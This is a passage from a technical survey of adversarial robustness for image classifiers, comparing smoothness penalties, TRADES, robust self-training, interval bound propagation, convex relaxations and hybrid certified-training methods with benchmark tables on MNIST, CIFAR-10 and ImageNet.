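The loss at any perturbed image differs from the clean loss by at most |δ·∇L(x)| + γ. LLR penalises both terms, evaluating the first at the perturbation that produces γ. During training, it takes a few gradient steps to find that perturbation, searching for the largest departure from linearity, whereas adversarial training searches for the highest loss. The idea came from measurements of adversarially trained networks, in which γ was around 10 after training with one or two PGD steps and around 0.1 with four or more.

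**TRADES** starts from an exact decomposition by Zhang and colleagues. Robust error is the share of images that the network gets wrong when clean plus the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of a decision boundary. They give each part its own term:

L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)).

The first term rewards correct labels. The second compares the network's output at x with its output at the perturbed image x′ without using the true label, so it penalises any change in the output. PGD finds x′ and has to start slightly away from x, because at x the two outputs are identical and the gradient is zero.

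The weight β sets the balance between the terms. On CIFAR-10, raising β from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under attack from 26.53% to 50.64% and reduced clean accuracy from 91.31% to 81.72%.

**Robust self-training (RST)** uses unlabelled images. An ordinarily trained network labels them, then a second network trains on all the images with a mixture of clean and attack loss. Raghunathan and colleagues used 500,000 extra images for CIFAR-10. Compared with plain adversarial training, RST raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 45.8% to 58.5% and clean accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8%. Self-training on the same images without the attack loss gave 96.4% clean accuracy but only 0.3% accuracy under attack.

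For a fair comparison with other methods, Yang and colleagues tested RST without the unlabelled images. What remains is adversarial training with a clean term added:

L(f(x), y) + λ · max over x′ of L(f(x′), y).

Adversarial training, TRADES and RST thus all run an attack at each training step. Gradient regularization runs none, and LLR searches only for curvature.

### How smoothness and attack accuracy compared in 2020

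Yang and colleagues trained ten networks on CIFAR-10: one by ordinary training, one each by gradient regularization, LLR and adversarial training, and three each by RST and TRADES with different weights. They attacked the networks with PGD-10, which takes ten steps, and estimated smoothness on the test images as

average over x of [ max over x′ of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖∞ ].

This is the largest total change in the ten scores per unit of ℓ∞ distance that a ten-step search could find. The search can miss the actual maximum, so the estimate is a lower bound on the true average. It cannot replace L in the guarantee, which needs an upper bound for each image.

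The table lists the networks from least to most smooth. Its last column gives accuracy under a stronger multi-targeted attack, which targets each wrong class in turn.

| Training method | Estimated constant | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | Multi-targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 425.71 | 93.81% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| LLR | 94.68 | 91.44% | 22.05% | 14.58% |
| Gradient regularization | 28.53 | 80.74% | 21.32% | 19.15% |
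| TRADES, β = 1 | 28.01 | 84.96% | 43.66% | 42.22% |
| Adversarial training | 26.23 | 83.51% | 43.51% | 42.11% |
| RST, λ = 2 | 23.80 | 83.87% | 41.75% | 40.06% |
| RST, λ = 1 | 23.15 | 84.61% | 40.89% | 39.29% |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 22.42 | 85.55% | 46.63% | 44.53% |
| RST, λ = 0.5 | 20.67 | 85.11% | 39.58% | 38.17% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 13.05 | 84.46% | 48.58% | 46.05% |

Yang and colleagues concluded that smoothness mostly correlates with accuracy under attack, though with diminishing returns. The extremes of the table support the correlation, since the least smooth network had zero accuracy under attack and the smoothest had the highest.

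In the middle of the table, smoothness does not track robustness. Gradient regularization and adversarial training produced almost equally smooth networks, with constants of 28.5 and 26.2, but their accuracies under attack were 21.3% and 43.5%. As the weight λ in RST increased, its networks became less smooth but more robust.

Rank correlation measures this agreement from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (identical orders). The correlation between smoothness and PGD-10 accuracy is about 0.68 across all ten networks but only about 0.11 among the seven trained with attacks. Most of the overall correlation therefore comes from the difference between those seven and the other three. The small positive correlation among the seven depends on one network, TRADES at β = 6, without which it is −0.43.

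The other datasets give inconsistent results for the same seven methods. The correlation is 0.39 on Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet sorted into nine classes, and 0.68 on SVHN under the multi-targeted attack. On MNIST, it is −0.43 for a small network and 0.89 for a larger one. With only seven networks, a correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level, and only the 0.89 on MNIST does. Yang and colleagues trained each network only once, so some of the differences in rank may be due to chance.

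The negative result on MNIST comes from the smaller network. There, TRADES at β = 6 gave by far the smoothest model, with a constant of 2.9, but its accuracy under attack was only 93.7%. Adversarial training reached 97.2% with a constant of 8.8. With the larger network, TRADES at β = 6 gave both the smoothest and the most robust model.

### Why equally smooth networks differ

Given the guarantee, one possible explanation is that the networks have different margins. The constants in the table measure the total change in all scores, and the margin cannot change by more than that total. For an image with the average constant of the adversarially trained network, a perturbation of 0.031 can therefore reduce the margin by at most 26.23 × 0.031, or about 0.81. With gradient regularization, the limit is about 0.88. If the estimates are close to the true values, the two networks need nearly the same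 margin to be safe. The adversarially trained network probably reaches that margin on many more test images.

Yang and colleagues did not report margins, so this remains an inference. An average constant could also hide differences between individual images. But a penalty on the gradient encourages small margins, because a network can reduce its gradients by shrinking all its scores, which also shrinks the margins.

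The small MNIST network trained with TRADES at β = 6 fits the same explanation. Its clean accuracy was 97.54%, against 99.31% for adversarial training, and this gap accounts for about half of its deficit under attack. The other half arose because the attack lowered its accuracy by 3.9 points, compared with 2.1 for adversarial training. Since the TRADES network was much smoother, it could lose more images to the attack only if its margins had shrunk by an even greater factor. The penalty was probably too strong for a network of that size.

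The second explanation is that robustness on training images generalises poorly to test images. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had about 93% attack accuracy on its training images but 43.5% on test images. For TRADES at β = 6, the figures were about 91% and 48.6%. Failure to generalise is thus the main reason these networks fall so far short of what the separation theorem allows. It does not explain why gradient regularization did worse, since that network had only about 25% attack accuracy even on its training images.

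Yang and colleagues tried to improve generalisation with dropout, which switches off random units during training. They added it to adversarial training, RST at λ = 2 and TRADES at β = 3 and β = 6, on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. In all eight cases, smoothness and PGD-10 accuracy moved in the same direction. For TRADES at β = 6 on CIFAR-10, the constant fell from 13.05 to 8.13 and accuracy rose from 48.58% to 52.32%. For adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the constant rose from 26.23 to 31.59 and accuracy fell from 43.51% to 43.07%. This is better evidence for a link than the comparison between methods, because the architecture and the training objective stayed the same.

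Weak attacks are a third possible explanation for the mismatch, since PGD-10 is weak by current standards. The multi-targeted attack reduced LLR's accuracy from 22.05% to 14.58%, but it left the order of the seven attack-trained networks unchanged, so their correlation with smoothness is still 0.11. The gap between gradient regularization and adversarial training widened slightly, from 22.2 to 23.0 points. A stronger suite such as AutoAttack might change the order, but nothing in these results suggests that weak attacks caused the mismatch.

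### The penalties depend on their implementation

The two penalties that did badly in this comparison have done much better elsewhere. Qin and colleagues reported that LLR reached 51.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a multi-targeted attack at 8/255, and 52.81% with a deeper network. Adversarial training scored 48.79% and 49.79% with the same two networks. Yang and colleagues' own implementation of LLR scored only 14.58% under a multi-targeted attack. The original implementation used softplus, a smooth replacement for the ReLU, because the method assumes a smooth loss.

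Results for gradient regularization vary just as widely. Zhang and colleagues implemented an earlier gradient penalty and measured 95.34% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but 0% under 20-step PGD. Finlay and Oberman described their version as competitive with adversarial training. Yang and colleagues used the public code for that version and evaluated it with ℓ∞ attacks, but the objective they state penalises the Euclidean norm of the gradient, which suits ℓ2 attacks.

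The type of activation function seems to matter most. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, trained a Swin Transformer, a modern image network with smooth activations, on clean ImageNet pictures with an ℓ1 gradient penalty. They compared it with an adversarially trained network of the same design under AutoAttack:

| Training method | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
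|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient regularization | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

At a radius of 4/255, the penalty achieved 92% of adversarial training's accuracy under attack with about 60% of the compute. The accuracy gap is smallest at small radii, as expected for a method that uses only the gradient at the clean image.

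To isolate the effect of the activation function, they trained two versions of ResNet-50 with the same penalty. The version with smooth GeLUs nearly matched adversarial training in both clean and attack accuracy. With ReLUs, clean accuracy fell sharply and attack accuracy hardly rose. A likely reason is that a ReLU network consists of linear pieces. Its gradient is constant within a piece and jumps at the edge, so a small gradient at the image constrains only the piece that contains the image. Finlay and Oberman had warned that the loss of a ReLU network can rise rapidly near an image even when the gradient at the image is small.

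These results show that networks can become robust without being trained on attacks, and that the poor scores of LLR and gradient regularization in the 2020 table partly reflect particular implementations. They do not make the constant a reliable predictor, because it still did not distinguish between the two networks with values near 27.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also measured gradients in published ImageNet networks. The average ℓ1 norm was 3,892 for an ordinary Swin-B and 37 for an adversarially trained one, and their accuracies under AutoAttack were 0.00% and 56.16%, respectively. The two other pairs differed by similar factors. Gradient size therefore works very well as a coarse indicator of robustness.

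The gradient norm can mislead for single images. Ten-step PGD failed on 0.25% of the images for the ordinary ResNet-50, and the average gradient norm on these was only 0.030. For the adversarially trained ResNet-50, the average on the images where PGD failed was 11.78, almost 400 times larger. Yet AutoAttack reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 0.00%, so these images were not robust either. Very confident predictions can mask the gradient in this way.

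### Tests of smoothness measures since 2022

Later tests mostly find that smoother networks do better under attack, but few compare enough networks to show whether smoothness is the reason. Tholeti and Kalyani (2022), in *The robust way to stack and bag*, applied the 2020 estimate to small MNIST networks. Among three convolutional networks, the constant fell from 13.5 to 4.6 to 2.5 as accuracy under PGD rose from 28.8% to 79.5% to 87.4%. The same order held among three fully connected networks. It did not hold across the two types, since a fully connected network with a constant of 18.6 reached 45.7% accuracy, well above the 28.8% of the convolutional network with a constant of 13.5. The attacks were weak, so this is minor evidence.

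*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) replaces the search with certified upper bounds on the local Lipschitz constant, which the guarantee requires. It compares a normally trained network with one trained to have small derivatives. The second network had a smaller bound and a lower failure rate under attack at every radius tested.

*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) compares two simple CIFAR-10 networks with similar clean accuracy, one of which was trained with weight constraints that limit its Lipschitz constant. Over 2,000 test images, the constrained network lost accuracy more gradually as the ℓ2 radius grew, and fooling it took larger perturbations. Matching the clean accuracy removes one important confounder. But each of these tests compares only two networks, so any other effect of the changed training could also explain the result.

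*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) includes a broader test across many networks pretrained on ImageNet. The test measures a spectral robustness score, based on how a network uses the different spatial frequencies in an image, rather than a Lipschitz constant. The score correlated with prediction errors under FGSM and PGD and on corrupted images. However, the networks differ in architecture and clean accuracy, and FGSM and PGD are weaker tests than AutoAttack. The result therefore supports the score as a rough way to rank very different networks, but does not show whether it could rank networks that have all been trained to resist attacks.

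Smoothness may also have a drawback when several networks vote on a label. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) accepts that a lower Lipschitz constant makes each network harder to attack, but conjectures that it also makes the networks' decision boundaries more alike, so that an adversarial example that fools one would fool the others more often. It supports this conjecture with a bound on the difference between two networks' losses on the same adversarial examples, and with an experiment on three ResNet-18 networks. If the conjecture holds more generally, the individual networks' Lipschitz constants would overstate how much robustness the group gains from smoothness.

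## Training with interval bounds and other relaxations

Certified training, unlike the smoothness penalties above, minimises a bound that provably holds over the whole perturbation set. Only crude methods can compute such a bound fast enough to use at every training step. Most work in this field is on training with crude bounds while losing as little accuracy as possible.

### Interval bound propagation, step by step

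Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the crudest method in common use. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) turned it into a practical training method in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. IBP keeps one interval per neuron, stored as a centre μ and a half-width r. For an ℓ∞ set, each input interval starts with the pixel's value as its centre and ε as its half-width.

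An affine layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix W and adds b. The interval becomes

μ′ = Wμ + b,  r′ = |W| r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The signs drop out because each input may lie at whichever end of its interval moves the output furthest. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so IBP simply applies it to both ends:

[μ − r, μ + r] → [max(0, μ − r), max(0, μ + r)].

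The last layer computes the scores, but the loss needs score differences. Suppose two scores are 5h and 4h, with h between 0 and 1. Their separate intervals are [0, 5] and [0, 4], which allow a difference as low as −4, although the true difference is h and never negative. Gowal and colleagues avoid this error by subtracting the weights before computing the bound. If w_y and w_j are the last layer's weights for the correct class and a rival, the difference between their scores is at least

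m_j = (w_y − w_j)·μ − |w_y − w_j|·r + b_y − b_j.

The smallest m_j is a lower limit on the worst-case margin, and if it is positive, the image is certified. The training loss is the cross-entropy of these limits:

L_IBP = log(1 + sum over j ≠ y of e^(−m_j)).

Interval bound propagation (IBP) takes about as much computation as running the network twice. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP, 8.5 seconds with seven-step PGD training, and two minutes with a method based on Wong and Kolter's that gives tighter bounds.

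Gowal and colleagues found that the radius has to start at zero and grow slowly during training. They also began with the clean loss alone and shifted weight to L_IBP until each loss counted for half. The final training radius can exceed the test radius: their best MNIST network at a test radius of 0.1 was trained at 0.2.

### Why the intervals are loose

Take an input x between −1 and 1 and the margin

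1 + ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x + 1),

which always equals 1. The input has centre 0 and half-width 1. Both hidden neurons then have centre 1 and half-width 1, so their intervals are [0, 2], and the ReLUs leave them unchanged. The output weights are 1 and −1, which gives a centre of 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 and a half-width of 1 + 1 = 2. IBP therefore reports [−1, 3] and fails to certify an input at which nothing can go wrong. With two classes, the loss is 1.31 instead of the true 0.31.

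Reaching −1 would require one neuron to output 0 while an identical neuron outputs 2. The intervals do not encode that the two outputs are always equal. Mao and colleagues note that such errors grow exponentially with the number of layers.

If a verifier stored each neuron as the expression x + 1, the two terms would cancel and it would get the exact answer. This works because x + 1 is never negative in the set, so the ReLU changes nothing. A neuron is unstable if the computed interval for its input includes both negative and positive values. A stable neuron either passes its input through everywhere in the set or outputs zero everywhere, so a linear expression describes it exactly. An unstable neuron may have a kink inside the set, so a linear bound has to leave a gap.

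De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, use the number of unstable neurons to indicate how loose a relaxation is. The number rose when they increased the radius or moved two classes of synthetic data closer together. They could not measure its separate effect on accuracy, because nobody can change that number and hold everything else fixed.

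### Linear relaxations: COAP and CROWN-IBP

Suppose an unstable neuron's input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0. The lowest straight line that stays above the ReLU joins its two ends:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Wong and Kolter's method, the convex outer adversarial polytope (COAP), uses uz/(u − l) as the lower bound, a line through the origin parallel to the upper one. Other papers call the same relaxation DeepZ or Fast-Lin. CROWN, a verification method, keeps the upper line but uses either 0 or z as the lower line, whichever encloses the smaller area. This is 0 if |l| ≥ u and z otherwise. Imposing both of CROWN's lower lines at once would be tighter, but requires solving an optimisation problem for every neuron. Zhu, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, cite a test in which this was 34 to 1,523 times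 slower than Fast-Lin.

The verifier then works backwards from the margin. It replaces each neuron by one of its two lines, the lower where the neuron raises the margin and the upper where it reduces it, and repeats this layer by layer until only pixels remain. The result is a linear function g·x + c, whose minimum over an ℓ∞ set is

g·x + c − ε‖g‖₁.

For an ℓ2 set, the Euclidean norm of g replaces the ℓ1 norm.

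CROWN runs a separate backward pass for every lower bound l and upper bound u inside the network, so its computation grows with the square of the depth. CROWN-IBP takes these inner bounds from IBP and runs a backward pass only for the final margins, so its computation grows in proportion to depth. Training usually starts with the CROWN-IBP bound and gradually moves to the plain IBP bound.

The toy network from the discussion of complete verification, with a trainable weight w added, shows how the bounds differ. Its margin is

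m(x) = ReLU(x + w) − x + 0.5, for x between −1 and 1,

and for w between −1 and 1 the true minimum is w + 0.5. COAP's bound works out as (1 + w)²/2 − 0.5.

| Lower limit on the margin | w = −0.1 | w = 0 | w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True minimum | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| IBP | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| COAP | −0.095 | 0 | 0.105 |
| CROWN | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.6 |

### The paradox of certified training

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) used five relaxations to test whether tighter bounds produce better networks. They should, because tighter bounds penalise fewer failures that cannot happen. The researchers measured each relaxation's tightness on an ordinary MNIST network, as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. They then trained networks with each relaxation and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it.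 One of the five, hBox, keeps exact expressions for stable neurons and intervals for unstable ones. CROWN-IBP here means the version that never moves to the plain IBP bound.

| Relaxation | Tightness | Continuous loss | Low sensitivity | Certified, MNIST at 0.3 | Certified, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7% | 20.0% |
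| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| COAP | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2% | out of memory |

IBP, the loosest relaxation, gave the highest certified accuracy on both datasets. hBox is provably tighter than IBP on every network, so the best network for hBox has a certified accuracy at least as high as the best network for IBP. Training with hBox did worse because gradient descent failed to find that network.

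Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties of the loss, the first of which is discontinuity. In the toy network, CROWN's bound jumps from −0.5 to 0.5 as w passes zero, because CROWN switches its lower line there. To the left of the jump the bound is flat, so the gradient doesn't indicate that a small increase in w would help.

The other property is sensitivity, meaning how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. COAP's bound has no jumps, but it contains the square of a weight even for a single neuron, and each further layer multiplies the degree. For a network with three layers of 100 neurons, the bound can be a ratio of polynomials of degree up to 60,000 when the first-layer weights move along a line. IBP's bound is piecewise linear along the same line. High-degree functions can have many poor local optima where training gets stuck.

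Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples*, observed the difficulty during training. Early in a CIFAR-10 run, while the radius was small, COAP and CROWN-IBP had lower losses than IBP, but by the time the radius reached 8/255, their losses were higher. Throughout the run, their losses varied widely along the direction of each update, while IBP's varied little.

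These comparisons change several things at once, but a more controlled experiment by Jovanović and colleagues isolates the effect of discontinuity. They deliberately loosened IBP by widening each interval before every ReLU by a varying amount of up to 2. The versions had comparable tightness but differed in how often the amount jumped. With few jumps, certified accuracy on MNIST was 78.3%. It fell to 68.0% with about a hundred times as many jumps and to 24.9% with three hundred times as many. When the widening was at most 0.01, the number of jumps made no difference. Discontinuity alone can therefore ruin training, but only if the jumps are large enough.

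### A remedy, and where the paradox fails

If a jagged loss is the problem, smoothing it should help. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, replace the loss at weights θ by its average over random changes to them:

L_σ(θ) = average of L(θ + η), with η drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

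The noise is added to the weights during training, whereas randomized smoothing adds it to the images. Balauca and colleagues prove that the averaged loss is continuous and differentiable everywhere. If the noise level σ is too small, bad local minima remain, and if it is too large, the loss becomes nearly flat.

The gradient of the loss averaged over random shifts of the weights has been approximated in two ways. The first compares the losses at many pairs of weights, θ + η and θ − η, where η is a random shift. It needs no gradients, but some runs took more than a week on eight GPUs. The second averages the gradients at two randomly shifted copies of the weights. It is up to 40 times faster, but it may not recover the gradient of the averaged loss if the original loss is discontinuous.

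On a small MNIST network at radius 0.1, ordinary gradients gave 91.23% certified accuracy with IBP and 90.04% with CROWN's relaxation. With the faster smoothing method, CROWN did better, reaching 91.88% compared with 90.46% for IBP. That supports the diagnosis. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, however, smoothed training with CROWN reached only 25.25%, compared with 29.12% for plain IBP on the same architecture. Starting from the IBP-trained network raised CROWN's result to 29.25%, barely above plain IBP. CROWN is also too computationally demanding for the larger networks with the best results.

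Even without smoothing, tighter relaxations sometimes do better than IBP at small radii. Jovanović and colleagues' fully connected MNIST network had 92.5% certified accuracy with COAP and 89.5% with IBP at radius 0.1. At 0.3, it had 64.2% with COAP and 74.0% with IBP. In Mao and colleagues' benchmark on CIFAR-10, CROWN-IBP did better than IBP at 2/255 and worse at 8/255. A likely reason for the advantage at small radii is that a small perturbation set leaves few neurons unstable, so the linear bounds are nearly exact and have fewer discontinuities.

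The paradox also seems not to hold for ℓ2 sets. De Bartolomeis and colleagues found that, judged by clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, COAP, the tightest method they tried, did best on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the two interval methods did worst. This is not direct evidence about certified accuracy. The shape of the set is a plausible explanation for the result. Interval methods enclose the ℓ2 ball in a box, while a linear bound can use the ball itself. In CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, the smallest box around a ball of radius 0.5 has corners 27.7 away from the centre.

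### Hybrid losses

Most recent methods keep IBP's well-behaved loss and weaken its pessimism by bringing in an attack.

SABR computes IBP bounds over a small box inside the perturbation set. An attack first finds a damaging point. SABR then moves that point inwards, if necessary, so that a box of half-width λε around it fits inside the set. With ε = 8/255 and λ = 0.25, the box has half-width 2/255, and its centre differs from the original input by at most 6/255 in each pixel. Setting λ = 0 gives the attack loss, and λ = 1 gives the full IBP loss.

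TAPS splits the network into two parts. IBP carries the whole perturbation set through the first part, which produces a box of possible intermediate values. PGD then searches that box for the values that most increase the loss after the second part. The box is too large, which raises the estimate of the worst-case loss, but the search may miss the worst point, which lowers it, so the two errors partly cancel. STAPS applies the same procedure to SABR's small box.

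De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, asked whether such constructions are necessary and found that simple mixtures do as well or better. MTL-IBP is a weighted average of the two losses, and Exp-IBP averages their logarithms, which amounts to a weighted product:

L_MTL = (1 − α) L_attack + α L_IBP,

L_Exp = L_attack^(1 − α) · L_IBP^α.

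Both range from the pure attack loss at α = 0 to the pure IBP loss at α = 1. De Palma and colleagues argue that this adjustable range matters more than the exact formula. In the earlier two-class example, the attack loss was 0.29, the true worst-case loss 0.51 and the verified loss 0.85. With α = 0.5, MTL-IBP gives 0.57, slightly above the true worst case, and Exp-IBP gives 0.50, slightly below it. However, De Palma and colleagues found that for MTL-IBP and SABR, better approximations of the worst-case loss did not necessarily produce better networks.

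Mao and colleagues trained the same architecture with most of these methods on CIFAR-10, tuning each one:

| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 57.11% | 48.25% | 32.59% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 35.34% |
| TAPS | 74.44% | 61.27% | 49.96% | 35.25% |
| STAPS | 77.05% | 64.21% | 51.49% | 35.11% |
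| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |

At 2/255, the hybrids' certified accuracy is five to eight points higher than IBP's, and their clean accuracy improves by even more. At 8/255, their certified accuracies are all within 0.2 points of IBP's, and only clean accuracy improves.

SABR leaves out most of the perturbation set and TAPS can miss the worst intermediate values, so their losses, like the mixtures, are not sound bounds. Mao and colleagues computed the certified accuracies in the table by running a complete verifier after training.

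### What bound training does to a network

Training a network with interval bound propagation (IBP) makes its interval bounds tighter. Gowal and colleagues compared plain interval bounds with a time-limited exact solver. On their CIFAR-10 network for 8/255, interval bounds certified 31.56% of test images and the solver certified 32.04%. At 2/255, the figures were 44.12% and 50.02%, so stronger verification helps more at the smaller radius.

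Networks adapt to the specific relaxation used in training. Jovanović and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST with IBP. At a perturbation radius of 0.3, its certified accuracy was 86.8% with intervals but less than 50% with the linear bounds of either COAP or CROWN. Intervals certified less than 1% of images for the networks trained with those linear bounds.

The formula r′ = |W| r suggests that training will favour small weights, since large ones widen the intervals. But shrinking all the weights also shrinks the margin, and Balauca and colleagues note that IBP does more than limit the size of weights. It also discourages cancellation between paths of opposite sign. For two successive linear layers, the true half-width depends on |W₂W₁| and IBP's on |W₂||W₁|. These are equal only if all the paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign. IBP training therefore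 tends to remove opposing paths like the two in the example with margin 1.

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) measured how training affects the tightness of interval bounds, using a score where 1 means that layer-by-layer intervals are as narrow as possible. With IBP training, the score rose as the perturbation radius grew, reaching 0.98, while PGD training barely changed it.

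Inactive neurons also help keep the bounds tight. A ReLU whose input stays negative over the whole set outputs zero and adds no width to the next layer, whereas an active one passes on its full width. Mao and colleagues found that fewer neurons are active in certified networks.

These restrictions make a network easier to verify but leave it fewer ways to tell classes apart. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Mao and colleagues' IBP network had 48.51% clean accuracy, compared with 78.71% for PGD training and 91.27% for ordinary training. The loss of accuracy was greater on ImageNet images downsampled to 64 × 64 pixels. At a radius of only 1/255, Gowal and colleagues' IBP network classified 15.96% of clean images correctly, compared with 48.48% for adversarial training, and interval bounds certified 6.13% of images.

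## Bound-trained networks under attack

Training with interval bounds (IBP) lowers clean accuracy, but clean accuracy alone does not determine accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the IBP network of Mao and colleagues is 30 points less accurate on clean images than their PGD-trained network. But attacks reduce the IBP network's accuracy by only 13.0 points, compared with 42.8 for the PGD-trained network, so their accuracies under attack are almost equal, at 35.48% and 35.93% respectively.

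Three studies directly compare certified training with adversarial training. Adversarial training performs better on most tasks in the earliest study, but certified training matches or outperforms it under some conditions in the later two.

### The 2023 comparison

De Bartolomeis and colleagues compared adversarial training with four certified methods: COAP, CROWN-IBP, IBP and FAST-IBP, a version of IBP that needs less computation. They attacked every network with an extended AutoAttack on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes). On most tasks, the certified networks did worse than the adversarially trained ones on both clean and attacked images. In the main comparison, their accuracy under attack was up to 15 points lower on CIFAR-10 and up to 20 points lower on Tiny ImageNet.

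The full CIFAR-10 results show how much the gap depends on the perturbation set. The table gives accuracy under attack, and each row includes the best certified method.

| Perturbation set | Adversarial training | Best certified method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 2/255 | 62.2% | 57.3% (COAP) | −4.9 |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 49.4% | 41.5% (FAST-IBP) | −7.9 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 30.2% | 32.7% (CROWN-IBP) | +2.5 |
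| ℓ2, 9/255 | 78.3% | 76.7% (COAP) | −1.6 |
| ℓ2, 18/255 | 75.4% | 68.4% (COAP) | −7.0 |
| ℓ2, 36/255 | 70.2% | 55.3% (COAP) | −14.9 |
| ℓ2, 72/255 | 61.4% | 37.0% (COAP) | −24.4 |

The 15-point figure comes from the ℓ2 radius of 36/255. At the ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, the best certified method was only about five points behind, although plain IBP was 14.8 points behind. Interval methods handle ℓ2 sets poorly, and at the ℓ2 radius of 72/255 both CROWN-IBP and FAST-IBP had 10% accuracy with or without an attack, no better than a constant classifier.

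MNIST under ℓ∞ perturbations was the exception. FAST-IBP beat adversarial training at all four radii, by 98.3% to 97.9% at 0.1, by 94.2% to 90.5% at 0.3 and by 89.6% to 67.9% at 0.4. But the adversarial training in this study was weak. Mao and colleagues reached 93.83% with PGD training at 0.3, on a different network. De Palma and colleagues, in the third study, also object that the training schedules and optimisers differed between methods. Certified training's wins on MNIST and at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 are therefore less impressive than they look, and its losses at smaller radii would probably have been larger against stronger adversarial training.

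### Radius, shape and class separation on concentric spheres

To find out what widens the gap, De Bartolomeis and colleagues used synthetic data whose geometry they could control. Each example is a point on one of two concentric spheres in ten dimensions, and the task is to tell which one. The distance between the two surfaces is the class separation. They trained networks with 100 hidden neurons on 500 such points, using either COAP or adversarial training.

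They first fixed the class separation at 20 and varied the ℓ2 perturbation radius. A boundary halfway between the spheres is 10 away from every point, so a perfectly robust classifier exists for any perturbation radius below 10. Even so, COAP fell further behind adversarial training on both clean and attacked points as the perturbation radius grew.

Next, they held the radius at 4 and moved the spheres closer together. The gap grew to as much as 30 points in clean accuracy and 35 points in attack accuracy.

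For the shape of the set, they allowed perturbations only along k random lines through the point, all at right angles to each other. Adding lines raises the chance that one points almost directly at the other sphere, without letting the attacker move any further. With more lines, the gap grew to as much as 25 points in clean accuracy and 45 in attack accuracy.

The same construction on CIFAR-10 gave gaps of up to 15 and 5 points. Both adversarial training and the evaluation could find the worst perturbation exactly by searching along each line, so a weak attack in training or testing cannot explain the difference. The likely cause is COAP's loose bounds or the difficulty of minimising them.

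All three changes reduce how loose a bound can be before it interferes with training. Suppose a relaxation treats a radius of 4 as if it were 6. This does no harm when the boundary is 10 away, but when it is 5 away, training penalises a robust classifier for errors that no permitted perturbation causes. The share of unstable neurons rises when the radius grows or the classes move closer together, and it also rose with the number of lines.

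These controlled experiments used only COAP. Their steady trend with radius does not hold for the best certified method in the ℓ∞ results on CIFAR-10. COAP trailed by 4.9, 10.3 and 7.7 points at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. At the largest radius, interval-based methods overtook both COAP and adversarial training.

### Eight training methods on one network

A fairer comparison holds the architecture fixed and tunes every method. In the CTBENCH benchmark, Mao and colleagues trained the same seven-layer convolutional network, CNN-7, with six certified and two adversarial methods. The adversarial methods were PGD training and EDAC, a newer method that uses an extra gradient step to make robustness carry over better from training to test images.

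They attacked the adversarially trained networks with AutoAttack. For the certified networks, they combined PGD with the complete verifier's search for counterexamples, a combination they found slightly stronger than AutoAttack on such networks. The table gives accuracy under these attacks.

| Method | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
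| PGD | 98.97% | 93.83% | 72.41% | 35.93% | 33.16% |
| EDAC | 98.95% | 95.02% | 72.42% | 42.48% | 33.16% |
| IBP | 98.27% | 94.30% | 56.10% | 35.48% | 19.84% |
| CROWN-IBP | 98.23% | 94.29% | 57.28% | 32.77% | 22.31% |
| SABR | 98.47% | 94.46% | 65.56% | 36.11% | 21.16% |
| TAPS | 98.58% | 94.66% | 62.62% | 35.69% | 21.71% |
| STAPS | 98.50% | 94.36% | 66.09% | 35.54% | 22.57% |
| MTL-IBP | 98.44% | 94.55% | 67.69% | 36.02% | 28.49% |

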